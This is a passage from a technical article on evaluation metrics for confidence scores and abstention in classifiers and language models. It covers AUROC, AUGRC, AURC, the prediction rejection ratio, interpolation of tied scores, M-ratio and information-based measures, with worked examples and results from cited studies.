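- X is wrong and T is correct, which has probability acc(1 − acc). A random wrong answer outranks a random correct one with probability 1 − AUROC. This contributes (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc).

Adding the two gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)².

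With an accuracy of 0.6 and an AUROC of 0.75, the formula gives 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14, which means that 14% of all questions would get a wrong answer, on average over all levels of coverage. A perfect ranking would have an AUGRC of 0.08, the second term, and a useless confidence score would have one of ½(1 − acc) = 0.20.

Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability that two random answers are both wrong, or that one is wrong and ranks above the other, which is correct. In the example, that probability is 0.28, twice the AUGRC, because it includes every pair of wrong answers and mixed pairs in either order. AUGRC is also part of the expected loss that Flach and colleagues calculated for a randomly chosen threshold. For these answers, that loss was 0.38, of which 0.14 (the AUGRC) comes from wrong answers that the system gives and 0.24 from correct answers that it withholds.

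For a fixed set of answers, accuracy doesn't depend on the confidence measure, so AUGRC and AUROC always rank confidence measures in the same order. In that case, AUGRC is AUROC on a different scale, though the new scale has a practical meaning. AURC often gives a different order. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence measures on six image datasets, averaging ranks over 500 resamples of each test set. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three measures on five of the six datasets. Some of the measures came with differently trained classifiers, so differences in accuracy also affected the rankings.

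### The prediction rejection ratio

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) assumes a person who correctly answers every question the system passes on. As the system passes on more questions, the error rate over all questions falls from the model's own error rate to zero. If the system chooses questions at random, the error rate falls in a straight line. A perfect score ranks every wrong answer below every correct one, so each question passed on removes one error until none are left. The prediction rejection ratio is the area between the random line and the score's actual curve, divided by the area between the random line and the perfect curve. It is 1 for a perfect score, 0 for one no better than random, and negative for one that tends to be higher on wrong answers.

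The error rate in this setup is the generalized risk, because a question passed to the person never counts as an error. The area under the actual curve is therefore AUGRC. In the ten-answer example, the random area is 0.20, the actual area 0.14 and the perfect area 0.08, so the ratio is 0.06/0.12 = 0.5. Substituting the formula for AUGRC shows that accuracy always cancels out, leaving

prediction rejection ratio = 2 × AUROC − 1.

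For right-or-wrong labels, the ratio is thus the Gini coefficient, and reporting it alongside AUROC gives the same result twice. Malinin and colleagues report ratios of 0.846, 0.725 and 0.708 for single networks on three image datasets, which correspond to AUROCs of 0.92, 0.86 and 0.85. They chose the ratio over the precision–recall area because that area depends on the error rate. The area ranked the datasets in the opposite order from the ratio. With errors as the positive class, it was 0.48, 0.70 and 0.78 on the same three datasets, where the error rates were 8%, 30% and 42%.

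### Two scores with the same area

Scores A and B, whose ROC curves cross, also show that different rankings can have the same area. For a model that gives 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, score A ranks 40 correct answers above the other 60 answers, which are tied, and score B ranks 10 wrong answers below the other 90, which are tied. Both scores have an AUROC of 0.75, so both have an AUGRC of 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2² = 0.06.

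If the system chooses at random among tied answers, the expected accuracy of the answers it gives is:

| Answers withheld | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 81.5% | 88.9% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| 40 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| 60 | 100% | 88.9% |

With score B, the first ten answers withheld are all wrong, leaving 80 correct answers out of 90. With score A, the first ten come from a group in which a third are wrong, so withholding them removes, on average, only 3.3 errors along with 6.7 correct answers. Withholding more than ten answers brings no further gain with score B, because the remaining errors have the same score as the correct answers. Only score A separates out a set of 40 answers with no errors.

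The better score therefore depends on how many answers the developer is willing to withhold. Score B is better when fewer than 40 are withheld, and score A is better when more than 40 are. AUROC and AUGRC are the same for both scores. If the system breaks ties at random, AURC is better for A (0.078) than for B (0.116), which would mislead a developer who planned to withhold only ten answers. A plot of the two full curves, or a short table like this one, would show where they cross.

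### The price of fewer errors

In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, drawing confidence scores for the correct ones from a distribution skewed high and for the wrong ones from a distribution skewed low. The two distributions overlapped enough to give an AUROC of 0.71. They then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so poor calibration could not explain the loss of correct answers. That loss was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

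The 5% in this result is a generalized risk because it is a share of all questions. After discarding 52% of its correct answers, the system answers 36% of all questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. About 12% of the answers it gives are therefore wrong, rather than the 5% a user might expect.

Getting the selective risk down to 5% would cost far more. The distributions that Yona and colleagues specify imply a loss of about 97% of the correct answers. The price also depends on the shape of the distributions, not only on AUROC. The table compares the simulation with two other scores for a model that is right 75% of the time. They have the same shapes as scores A and B, but isolate 42% of a group instead of half, which gives them an AUROC of 0.71 as well:

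| Score with an AUROC of 0.71 | Correct answers lost when 5% of questions get a wrong answer | Correct answers lost when 5% of the answers given are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation by Yona and colleagues | 52% | about 97% |
| 42% of correct answers at the top, the rest tied | 46% | 54% |
| 42% of wrong answers at the bottom, the rest tied | 66% | target out of reach |

The last score cannot reach the second target because 16% of the answers in its large tied group are wrong, and withholding part of that group at random does not change this share. The simulation is therefore good evidence that abstention can lose many answers when the AUROC is about 0.7. But the losses at 0.7, 0.85 and 0.95 all depend on the simulated score distributions, so they may differ for other scores with the same AUROC.

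### Sparse scores and interpolation

Tied scores leave gaps in these curves. A threshold either keeps a whole tied group or withholds it, so a threshold on the ten example answers can withhold six or nine of them but not seven or eight. To calculate an area, the analyst has to fill the gap. Stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy at its last value until the next threshold the system can use. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between the two points. For the ten answers, the AUARC is 0.745 with stepwise interpolation and 0.790 with linear interpolation.

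Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, show that this choice can reverse a ranking of confidence measures. They tested five measures on four classification tasks: two that label the sentiment of film reviews, one that sorts questions by topic and one that judges whether a product fits a search query. The test sets ranged from 872 to 8,604 examples. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, the average results were:

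| Confidence measure | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise | Share of scores at the five most common values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) | 100% |
| Stated percentage | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) | 92% |
| Stated percentage for the better of two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) | 93% |
| Average stated percentage over four samples | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) | 45% |
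| Probability of the label's tokens | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) | 0% |

Agreement among samples falls from first to last, while the token probabilities, which hardly ever tie, keep the same value. Agreement also fell from first to last among four measures with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Qwen3-32B, agreement also ranks last by AUROC, which gives half credit for ties, at 0.573.

Most of the inflation can come from answers with the highest confidence score. All four samples often match, and no threshold can split this unanimous group. Accuracy at a rejection rate of 100% is set to 1 by convention, although the system then gives no answers. Linear interpolation draws a line from the unanimous group's accuracy to this artificial point, so the area under the curve includes accuracies that no threshold achieves. If 85% of answers were unanimous and 70% of those were right, the extra triangle would have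 an area of 0.85 × 0.30/2 ≈ 0.13, close to the actual drop of 0.125.

The problem is clearest when every answer has the same score, because the only real point on the curve is then the overall accuracy, acc. Stepwise interpolation gives an AUARC of acc, but linear interpolation gives (acc + 1)/2. Merdjanovska and colleagues also tested random confidences with Qwen3-32B and got an AUARC of 0.652, roughly the model's average accuracy. At that accuracy, a constant score would get 0.826 with linear interpolation and beat all five real measures.

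A system can also fill the gaps by choosing at random among tied answers, as the optimal rules of Franc and colleagues allow. The number of wrong answers then grows in a straight line with coverage, but accuracy does not. If the system in the ten-answer example keeps two answers, the one at 0.95 and a random one from the three at 0.90, its expected accuracy is 83%. The straight line between the neighboring points gives 92%. Applying all three methods to scores A and B, with 80 correct and 20 wrong answers, gives these values of AUARC:

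| How the gaps are filled | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| Random choice among tied answers | 0.922 | 0.884 |
| Straight lines in accuracy | 0.940 | 0.934 |

Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation as the standard, which is right for a system that applies a fixed threshold. The second row shows what a system that can choose at random among ties would achieve. Interpolating accuracy linearly is wrong for both systems. AUGRC avoids the problem because generalized risk grows linearly under random choice, so linear interpolation is exact and consistent with how AUROC treats ties.

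Developers often make this choice in published code without stating it. Merdjanovska and colleagues traced linear interpolation in several projects to a general-purpose area function in scikit-learn, a Python library that has no dedicated function for AUARC. They also examined LM-Polygraph, a package for testing uncertainty scores, which treats each answer as a separate threshold even when scores tie. They say this approximates linear interpolation if tied answers are in random order. But it does not inflate the top group's accuracy as linear interpolation does, because a random part of that group has the same expected accuracy as the whole. For classification, LM-Polygraph's version of the prediction rejection ratio is equivalent to AUARC, so it differs from the ratio Malinin and colleagues defined.

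*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports two similar faults in earlier code for AURC. One program treated tied answers as separate thresholds, so the result depended on their order. In the ten-answer example, AURC would range from 0.205 to 0.289 depending on where the wrong answer falls among the three tied at 0.90. Another program let the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage that a threshold could reach, which favored scores with many ties at the top. The paper's corrected version keeps the risk from that lowest coverage constant down to zero coverage.

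Having few distinct confidence scores also limits which thresholds a developer can choose, whichever area the report gives. On SST-2, the smaller of the film-review datasets, Qwen3-32B stated only eight distinct confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Withholding 23.6% of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%. The next threshold withheld 39.7% and gave 98.7%, so a developer who needed 98% would have to withhold another 16% of the answers because accuracy was 0.1 points too low.

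Merdjanovska and colleagues reduced these jumps by averaging over all the digits the model might have produced in each position of the stated percentage, weighted by their probabilities. This raised the number of distinct confidence scores on SST-2 from eight to 630, and the model reached 98% accuracy when 28.1% of the answers were withheld. Averaged over the four datasets, the stepwise AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736. Averaging four stated percentages gave about the same result but took four runs instead of one. The method needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

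Newer models have the same problem. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave many answers a confidence of 100, but their accuracy was 79%, compared with 78% for all its answers. Even the strictest threshold therefore left an error rate of 21%. Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for this model, but if their averages held within each dataset, AUROC could not exceed 0.57, so at least one of the figures is doubtful.

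*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested small models on 2,100 decisions about whether high-school students had explained a mathematical idea correctly. The small model stated its confidence in each decision, and a larger model took over when that confidence fell below a threshold. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite used only three distinct confidence values and had an AUROC of 0.678, and no threshold brought the combined system close to the larger model's agreement with human graders. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 13 values and had an AUROC of 0.857. Its combined system nearly matched the larger Claude model's agreement with human graders (0.802 against 0.819, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) at 76% lower cost. Using more values gives a developer more thresholds to choose from, but it doesn't ensure that wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. GPT-5.4 nano used 36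 values and had an AUROC of only 0.757.

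## Comparing models that make different errors

Two models get different questions wrong, and researchers disagree about whether a comparison of their AUROCs then means anything.

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that AUROCs for error detection cannot be compared between models. Detecting errors is a classification task in which the items are a model's answers and the classes are "right" and "wrong". One model may get a question right that another gets wrong, so the two models' AUROCs measure performance on different classification tasks. The paper is about image classifiers, but its reasoning applies equally to language models.

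They make an exception for tests in which the labels do not depend on the model, such as detecting images from a different source than the training data. To compare models, they suggest plotting accuracy against the share of answers withheld. They advise against using a confidence threshold in place of that share, since at a threshold of 0.9 one model may withhold far more answers than another simply because its scores are lower overall.

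AUROC can be compared across models that make different errors, because it is always the probability that a random correct answer receives a higher confidence score than a random incorrect one. But a difference between two models can be hard to explain. Suppose a model's only remaining errors are popular misconceptions, which it states with high confidence. Its AUROC may be lower than that of a weaker model that also makes many low-confidence mistakes on obscure facts. This difference could come entirely from the kinds of errors each model makes.

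### A higher AUROC from a less accurate model

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, show that making a model worse can raise its AUROC. They take a model's least confident correct answers and replace them with wrong ones, leaving every confidence score as it was. Doing this to the ten-answer example gives:

| Correct answers made wrong | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC (lower is better) |
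|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.75 | 0.140 |
| The one at 0.55 | 50% | 0.84 | 0.165 |
| Those at 0.55 and 0.60 | 40% | 0.92 | 0.200 |
| All except the one at 0.95 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.405 |

When the answer at 0.55 was correct, it ranked below two incorrect answers, at 0.90 and 0.70, which made two misordered pairs. Changing it to incorrect removes those pairs and adds five correctly ordered ones, because it ranks below all five remaining correct answers.

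Ding and colleagues did the same with a real network that classified 10,000 small photographs. Turning its 300 least confident correct predictions into errors cut accuracy from 95.3% to 92.3% but raised AUROC from 0.937 to 0.981. The area under the precision–recall curve, with errors as the positive class, rose even more, from 0.43 to 0.92. AURC, the average error rate over all levels of coverage, worsened from 0.44% to 0.61%.

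No user should prefer the altered network, because at any threshold it answers the same questions as the original and makes at least as many mistakes. Ding and colleagues conclude that comparing AUROCs is fair only when the underlying predictions are the same, and they recommend AURC for comparing different models.

They also prove that if two models have the same accuracy, one has the better ROC curve throughout if and only if it has the better risk–coverage curve throughout. AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC, so when accuracies are equal, the model with the higher AUROC always has the better AUGRC, even if the models get entirely different questions wrong. When choosing a system, then, AUROC can be misleading if the models get different numbers of questions wrong, but not merely because they get different questions wrong.

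### The reply from 523 image classifiers

In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) defend AUROC as a way to compare models. They consider it unrealistic to raise AUROC by changing a model's answers while keeping its confidence scores fixed, because a model that changed its answer would almost certainly change its confidence too. They also argue that the higher AUROC reflects a real improvement. If the changes continue until AUROC reaches 1, the model's scores separate all its errors from its correct answers, so a user can accept the high-scoring answers without risk.

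This second argument leaves out the comparison with the original model. In the last row of the table, a user can safely accept the answer at 0.95, but the unaltered model gives the same correct answer at that threshold. The alterations only make every answer below the threshold wrong. As a result, the scores describe the model's errors better, but the user gets no additional correct answers.

Galil and colleagues found stronger evidence by testing 523 real models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the probability of the chosen class as the confidence score. The rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. If making more mistakes generally raised a model's AUROC, the correlation would be clearly negative.

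A correlation near zero can still hide strong relationships that cancel out. Galil and colleagues also report it separately for families of models with similar designs:

| Family | Models | Rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 31 | 0.84 |
| XCiT, trained with distillation | 28 | 0.60 |
| XCiT, trained without distillation | 28 | −0.68 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 |
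| ResNeXt | 7 | −0.96 |

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, reversed the sign of the correlation between AUROC and accuracy in the XCiT family. A developer who picked the EfficientNetV2 model with the highest AUROC would probably get one of the less accurate versions.

The two studies are compatible. Ding and colleagues prove that AUROC can rise because accuracy has fallen, while Galil and colleagues find that less accurate models do not generally have higher AUROCs. Galil and colleagues' correlation does not show whether a particular difference in AUROC comes from better confidence scores or from errors that are easier to detect. It also comes from one dataset and one kind of confidence measure, so it may not hold for language models.

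### Choosing a system to use

Much of the dispute comes from confusing the question of which system is better to use with the question of which model's confidence scores better reflect its own errors. The answer to the first must depend on accuracy, because users benefit from correct answers as well as from warnings about wrong ones.

Suppose model X has an accuracy of 0.90 and an AUROC of 0.70, while model Y has an accuracy of 0.70 and an AUROC of 0.85. Y's scores separate right from wrong answers better. Applying the formula from the previous section gives

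X: AUGRC = 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.10 + ½ × 0.10² = 0.032

Y: AUGRC = 0.15 × 0.70 × 0.30 + ½ × 0.30² = 0.077.

Averaged over all levels of coverage, X gives a wrong answer to 3.2% of questions and Y to 7.7%. Better confidence scores for Y could not close this gap, because even if Y ranked its answers perfectly, its AUGRC would be 0.045, still above X's 0.032.

AUGRC averages over every level of coverage, though, and a developer may need only one. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal spread, the error rates among the answers given are:

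| Coverage | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 1.6% |

X is better for most purposes, but Y is better for a user who needs only a small set of very reliable answers.

Galil and colleagues give a more extreme example with two models that predict stock prices. One is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence. The other is right 40% of the time, but gives 60% confidence whenever it is right and 40% whenever it is wrong. AURC and AUGRC both rank the first model higher. An investor who can ignore most stocks would do better with the second, because every prediction it makes with 60% confidence is correct.

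Two real classifiers in the same paper showed a similar pattern. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM. Yet no threshold raised EfficientNet's accuracy above 95%, while ViT exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. A developer with a fixed accuracy target should therefore compare the coverage each model achieves at that target. When the target is unknown, AUGRC is a reasonable summary, but developers should report it with the accuracy and AUROC that determine it.

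### Adjusting for performance on the task

AUROC tends to rise with task performance, which makes it harder to work out which model's scores better reflect its own errors. Guggenmos (2021) explains in *Measuring metacognitive performance* that a person has to guess more often on a hard task, and even someone with perfect insight cannot tell which guesses happen to be right. Psychologists therefore developed a measure that compares a person's confidence ratings with the best that their task performance would allow.

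It starts with d′ ("d-prime"), which measures performance on a task with two possible answers and does not use confidence at all. Suppose a model has to decide whether a sentence comes from speech or writing. It labels 84% of the written sentences as written, which is the hit rate, and 16% of the spoken ones as written, which is the false-alarm rate. Converting both rates to z-scores gives

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 1 − (−1) = 2.

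The theory behind d′ assumes that each sentence gives the model some amount of internal evidence that the sentence was written. This amount follows one bell curve for spoken sentences and another for written ones. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and their centers are d′ apart. The model answers "written" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off and "spoken" otherwise.

An ideal observer in this theory bases its confidence on how far the evidence is from the cut-off. Evidence close to the cut-off could easily have come from either kind of sentence, so those answers are little better than guesses. Evidence far from it is rarely misleading. The value of d′ therefore determines how well the ideal observer's confidence can separate correct from incorrect answers. With the cut-off halfway between the two curves, the results are:

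| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

An AUROC of 0.80 is therefore the maximum for confidence based on this evidence when d′ is 2, but it is well below the maximum when d′ is 3.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Suppose the model with a d′ of 2 has confidence ratings with an AUROC of only 0.66. According to the table, an ideal observer would produce that AUROC with a d′ of 1, so the model's meta-d′ is about 1. In practice, software finds meta-d′ by fitting the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that received each rating.

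The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, here 1/2 = 0.5. Another model with the same AUROC of 0.66 but a d′ of 1 would have an M-ratio of 1, because its confidence reflects all the evidence behind its answers. Values below 1 mean the confidence ratings don't reflect all of this evidence. Values above 1 can occur if the model gains information after choosing its answer, or because of sampling noise.

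### Three models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean applied this method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a piece of text was positive or negative, whether a sentence was spoken or written, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 texts in the first task, where d′ was above 3 and errors were therefore rare, and 10,000 in each of the others.

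The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence fell short of the ideal on every task. AUROC closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks while the M-ratio did not, which suggests that the differences in AUROC mostly reflected task difficulty.

DeepSeek judging positive and negative texts had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral judging spoken and written sentences. Servajean and Servajean chose this pair to show how AUROC can mislead, but the two differ in both model and task, and few developers would choose a model by comparing results from different tasks.

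AUROC and the M-ratio led to similar conclusions about models compared on the same task, even for the deleted "the", where GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model. GPT-5 also had the highest M-ratio on that task, but the differences were too uncertain to establish that they mattered in practice. The study is therefore better evidence for adjusting comparisons between tasks than between models.

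### How well the adjustment works

Research on people shows that the M-ratio removes most of the effect of task performance, but not all of it. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on existing data from two-choice experiments. One analysis compared easy and hard versions of the same task. Another recoded people's confidence ratings to make them generally higher or lower. An ideal measure would stay the same in both cases. The table gives the average changes as Cohen's d:

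| Measure | Change when the task is easier | Change when ratings are higher |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Mean gap | 1.81 | 0.54 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| AUROC divided by the AUROC expected from d′ | −0.39 | 0.09 |

The M-ratio falls slightly when the task gets easier, so it overcorrects. Guggenmos also found this in a large database of confidence experiments, where the M-ratio fell by about 0.08 for each unit increase in d′. The difference between meta-d′ and d′ was worse, falling by 0.17 per unit.

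Dividing by d′ also adds noise. Among people who had completed at least 400 trials, Guggenmos found that 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, the shares were 4% and 10%. Rahnev compared scores from the same people on different days and found a reliability (where 1 is perfect agreement) of only 0.42 for the M-ratio with 400 trials, compared with 0.75 for the mean gap. Some of this inconsistency may reflect real day-to-day changes in people's insight.

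A small difference in M-ratio between two language models is weak evidence that one has better confidence scores, especially if their accuracies differ or one gives much higher scores overall.

### Open-ended questions

The M-ratio needs a task with two possible answers, because d′ is defined by how often the model chooses each one. Most questions people ask language models don't have just two possible answers. Researchers can instead treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two categories, but Servajean and Servajean warn that this may violate the method's assumptions.

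Cacioli took this approach in the first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, which tested four models on trivia questions. The analysis sorted the answers into eight groups by mean token log-probability. It treated the upper four groups as answers the model had judged correct and the lower four as answers it had judged incorrect, and took distance from the middle as confidence in that judgment. But the models had only written answers and had never judged whether they were correct.

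Both d′ and meta-d′ came from the same log-probabilities and correctness labels. Here d′ measures how much more often correct answers than incorrect ones fall in the upper half of the log-probabilities, while meta-d′ measures how well an answer's distance from the middle indicates whether it is in the half that matches its label (upper for correct, lower for incorrect). If the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal spread, the two measures are equal and their ratio, the M-ratio, is 1, however well or badly the scores separate the answers. A departure from 1 would reflect the shape of the distributions or sampling noise, and would not show whether the model had failed to use information available to it.

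The original results fit this explanation. Three of the four models had M-ratios between 0.98 and 1.05, with confidence intervals that included 1. The exception was Mistral, at 0.85, whose two distributions also differed most in spread. Mistral ranked first by AUROC and last by M-ratio, and Cacioli initially took this reversal as evidence that the two metrics measured different properties of the models. Cacioli withdrew the M-ratio in a later version, arguing that it is undefined for open-ended questions.

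The ratio stays close to 1 only when there are enough data and d′ is not too small. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) used the same method on four subject areas, with 581 to 956 questions each. Cacioli ran one Llama model on the same questions in two number formats, one of them compressed to save memory. For arts questions, the M-ratio was 0.61 in the compressed format and 1.54 in the other. Across the four subject areas, the rank correlation between the M-ratios in the two formats was 0.00, while the AUROC ranking was the same in both.

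Cacioli attributes this to compression changing d′ by different amounts in different subjects. Noise is at least as plausible. The values of d′ were between 0.37 and 0.89, so small errors in them could change the ratio greatly. The study also compared meta-d′ for science questions after two kinds of extra training. It was 0.54 after training on science questions only and 0.59 after training on all four subjects, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.46 to 0.42, a range wider than either value.

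### Information about correctness

Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure from information theory that does not require a two-choice task. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed measuring the mutual information between confidence and correctness, which is how much the confidence score reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) lists measures of this kind as alternatives to the M-ratio that rely less on assumptions about distributions.

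If a is accuracy, the uncertainty before seeing any score is the entropy of correctness,

H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

The entropy of correctness, H(a), is 1 bit when half the answers are right and 0 when all are right or all are wrong. To find the mutual information, the analyst groups answers by confidence, calculates the entropy within each group, and subtracts the average of these entropies from H(a). *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (Fitousi, 2025) also describes the measure as a difference between two entropies. Cacioli divides the mutual information by H(a), so that 0 means the scores carry no information about correctness and 1 means they remove all uncertainty about it.

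In the ten-answer example, accuracy is 60% and H(a) is 0.97 bits. Suppose the analyst splits the answers into the five scoring 0.80 or more, four of which are correct, and the other five, two of which are correct. The groups' entropies are 0.72 and 0.97 bits, averaging 0.85. The mutual information is 0.97 − 0.85 = 0.12 bits, and dividing by H(a) gives 0.13.

The result depends heavily on the grouping. If each distinct score forms its own group, only the group of three answers at 0.90 contains both correct and incorrect ones, and the normalized information rises from 0.13 to 0.72. Most of this increase is spurious, because a group of one answer always has zero entropy. Cacioli guards against this by also calculating the measure after shuffling the labels, which shows how much information would appear by chance.

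Mutual information also ignores the direction of the relationship, so a score that is always higher on wrong answers would get the same value as one that is always higher on correct answers.

Dividing by H(a) does not remove the effect of accuracy either. For example, a score that flags 90% of errors and 10% of correct answers has an AUROC of 0.90 at any accuracy, but its normalized information is 0.53 when half the answers are correct and 0.45 when 90% are. The M-ratio was meant to remove this effect, but it requires a two-choice task, which normalized information does not.

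After Cacioli switched to this measure and corrected the labels, it ranked the four models exactly as AUROC did, on both the trivia questions and a second dataset of 3,000 questions. The reported conflict between AUROC and efficiency disappeared, though four models are too few to show that the two measures always agree.

Cacioli's results also show how the model with the most informative scores can differ from the best one to use. The AUGRC values below follow from the reported accuracy and AUROC on the trivia questions:

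| Model | AUROC | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on the most confident half | Gain | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.847 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 26.3 points | 0.174 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.833 | 58.4% | 82.8% | 24.4 points | 0.127 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.760 | 62.7% | 80.1% | 17.4 points | 0.126 |

Llama-3-8B-Base has the highest AUROC and gains the most from withholding half its answers, but it is still the least accurate of the three models. Gemma is the best choice if the system has to answer every question, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct is better if the system can withhold half its answers.

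## Separating questions or separating answers to one question

In their study of token-level certainty, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that answers two questions ten times each, getting the first right nine times and the second right once. A confidence measure scores every answer to the first question 1 and every answer to the second 0. These scores have a high AUROC but cannot separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

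The 20 answers form 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers are to the same question | 18 | 9 |
| Correct answer to the first question, incorrect answer to the second | 81 | 81 |
| Correct answer to the second question, incorrect answer to the first | 1 | 0 |

The AUROC of the pooled answers is 90/100 = 0.90, but within each question it is 0.5, because all the scores tie. The separation comes entirely from the first question being easier. In general,

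pooled AUROC = w × A_same + (1 − w) × A_diff,

where w is the share of pairs whose two answers are to the same question, and A_same and A_diff are the points per pair for same-question and different-question pairs. If the model answers every question equally often and with the same accuracy, w is 1 divided by the number of questions, or 0.5% for a test of 198 questions. If accuracy varies between questions, w is even smaller. Most tests collect only one answer per question, so they contain no same-question pairs at all, and their AUROC is no evidence that a score can pick the best of several answers.

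### Datasets of unequal difficulty

Pooling datasets or subjects has the same effect. Suppose a model gets 80% of science questions right and 40% of history questions, and a test has equal numbers of each. Scoring every science answer 1 and every history answer 0 gives an AUROC of 0.71, because two thirds of the correct answers are about science and three quarters of the incorrect ones are about history. These scores contain no information about individual answers beyond their subject.

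Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well a classifier can separate correct from incorrect answers using the question alone. They trained it to predict whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would answer a question correctly, giving it only a representation of the question from a separate model with 22.7 million parameters. Its AUROC was still between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

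The highest value was on ParaRel, a set of factual questions on which Llama's accuracy varied greatly by subject. When the training and test questions came from different subjects, the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58. The AUROC of a classifier that used Llama's internal states also fell on new subjects, from 0.89 to 0.70.

Seo and colleagues regard separation based on the question alone as a shortcut. This criticism is fair if the aim is to measure a model's self-knowledge, or if developers will use the score on new subjects. But a system that will receive the same mix of questions can benefit from withholding answers on its weak subjects. A useful baseline for a pooled AUROC is the AUROC obtained by scoring each answer with the model's average accuracy on that question's subject. In the science and history example, a confidence measure with an AUROC of 0.71 would do no better than this baseline.

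Researchers can also try to compare subjects or languages at equal difficulty, but difficulty is hard to match. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares seven models' confidence on questions in English and in African languages. On one dataset, 54% to 91% of the gap in AUROC remained when comparing only questions of equal difficulty in English. However, the models still made more mistakes in the African languages at almost every difficulty level, and the estimated gap in AUROC was close to zero where accuracy was equal, so the remaining gap may reflect difficulty. The comparison also left out groups of easy questions that a model always got right in English, because AUROC is undefined without errors.

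### When pooling hides separation

Pooling can also make a good score look useless if its scale differs between datasets. Suppose correct answers score 0.9 and incorrect ones 0.8 on dataset A, while correct answers score 0.5 and incorrect ones 0.4 on dataset B. AUROC is 1 on each dataset, but A's incorrect answers score higher than B's correct ones, which lowers the pooled AUROC. If the datasets are the same size, the pooled AUROC is 0.75 when the model is right half the time on both, and 0.19 when its accuracy is 10% on A and 90% on B.

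Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, found a similar effect in scores computed from a Llama model's internal states. They gave the model correct and incorrect answers to multiplication problems, questions about the year of a historical event, and questions about how often a word appears in a list. For the largest errors, one score had AUROCs of 0.92, 0.69 and 0.53 on the three tasks, but only 0.57 on all of them together. Part of this drop may instead come from the choice of layer. Each AUROC is the highest from any of the model's 32 layers, and the best layer differed between tasks, but the pooled result had to use one layer for all three.

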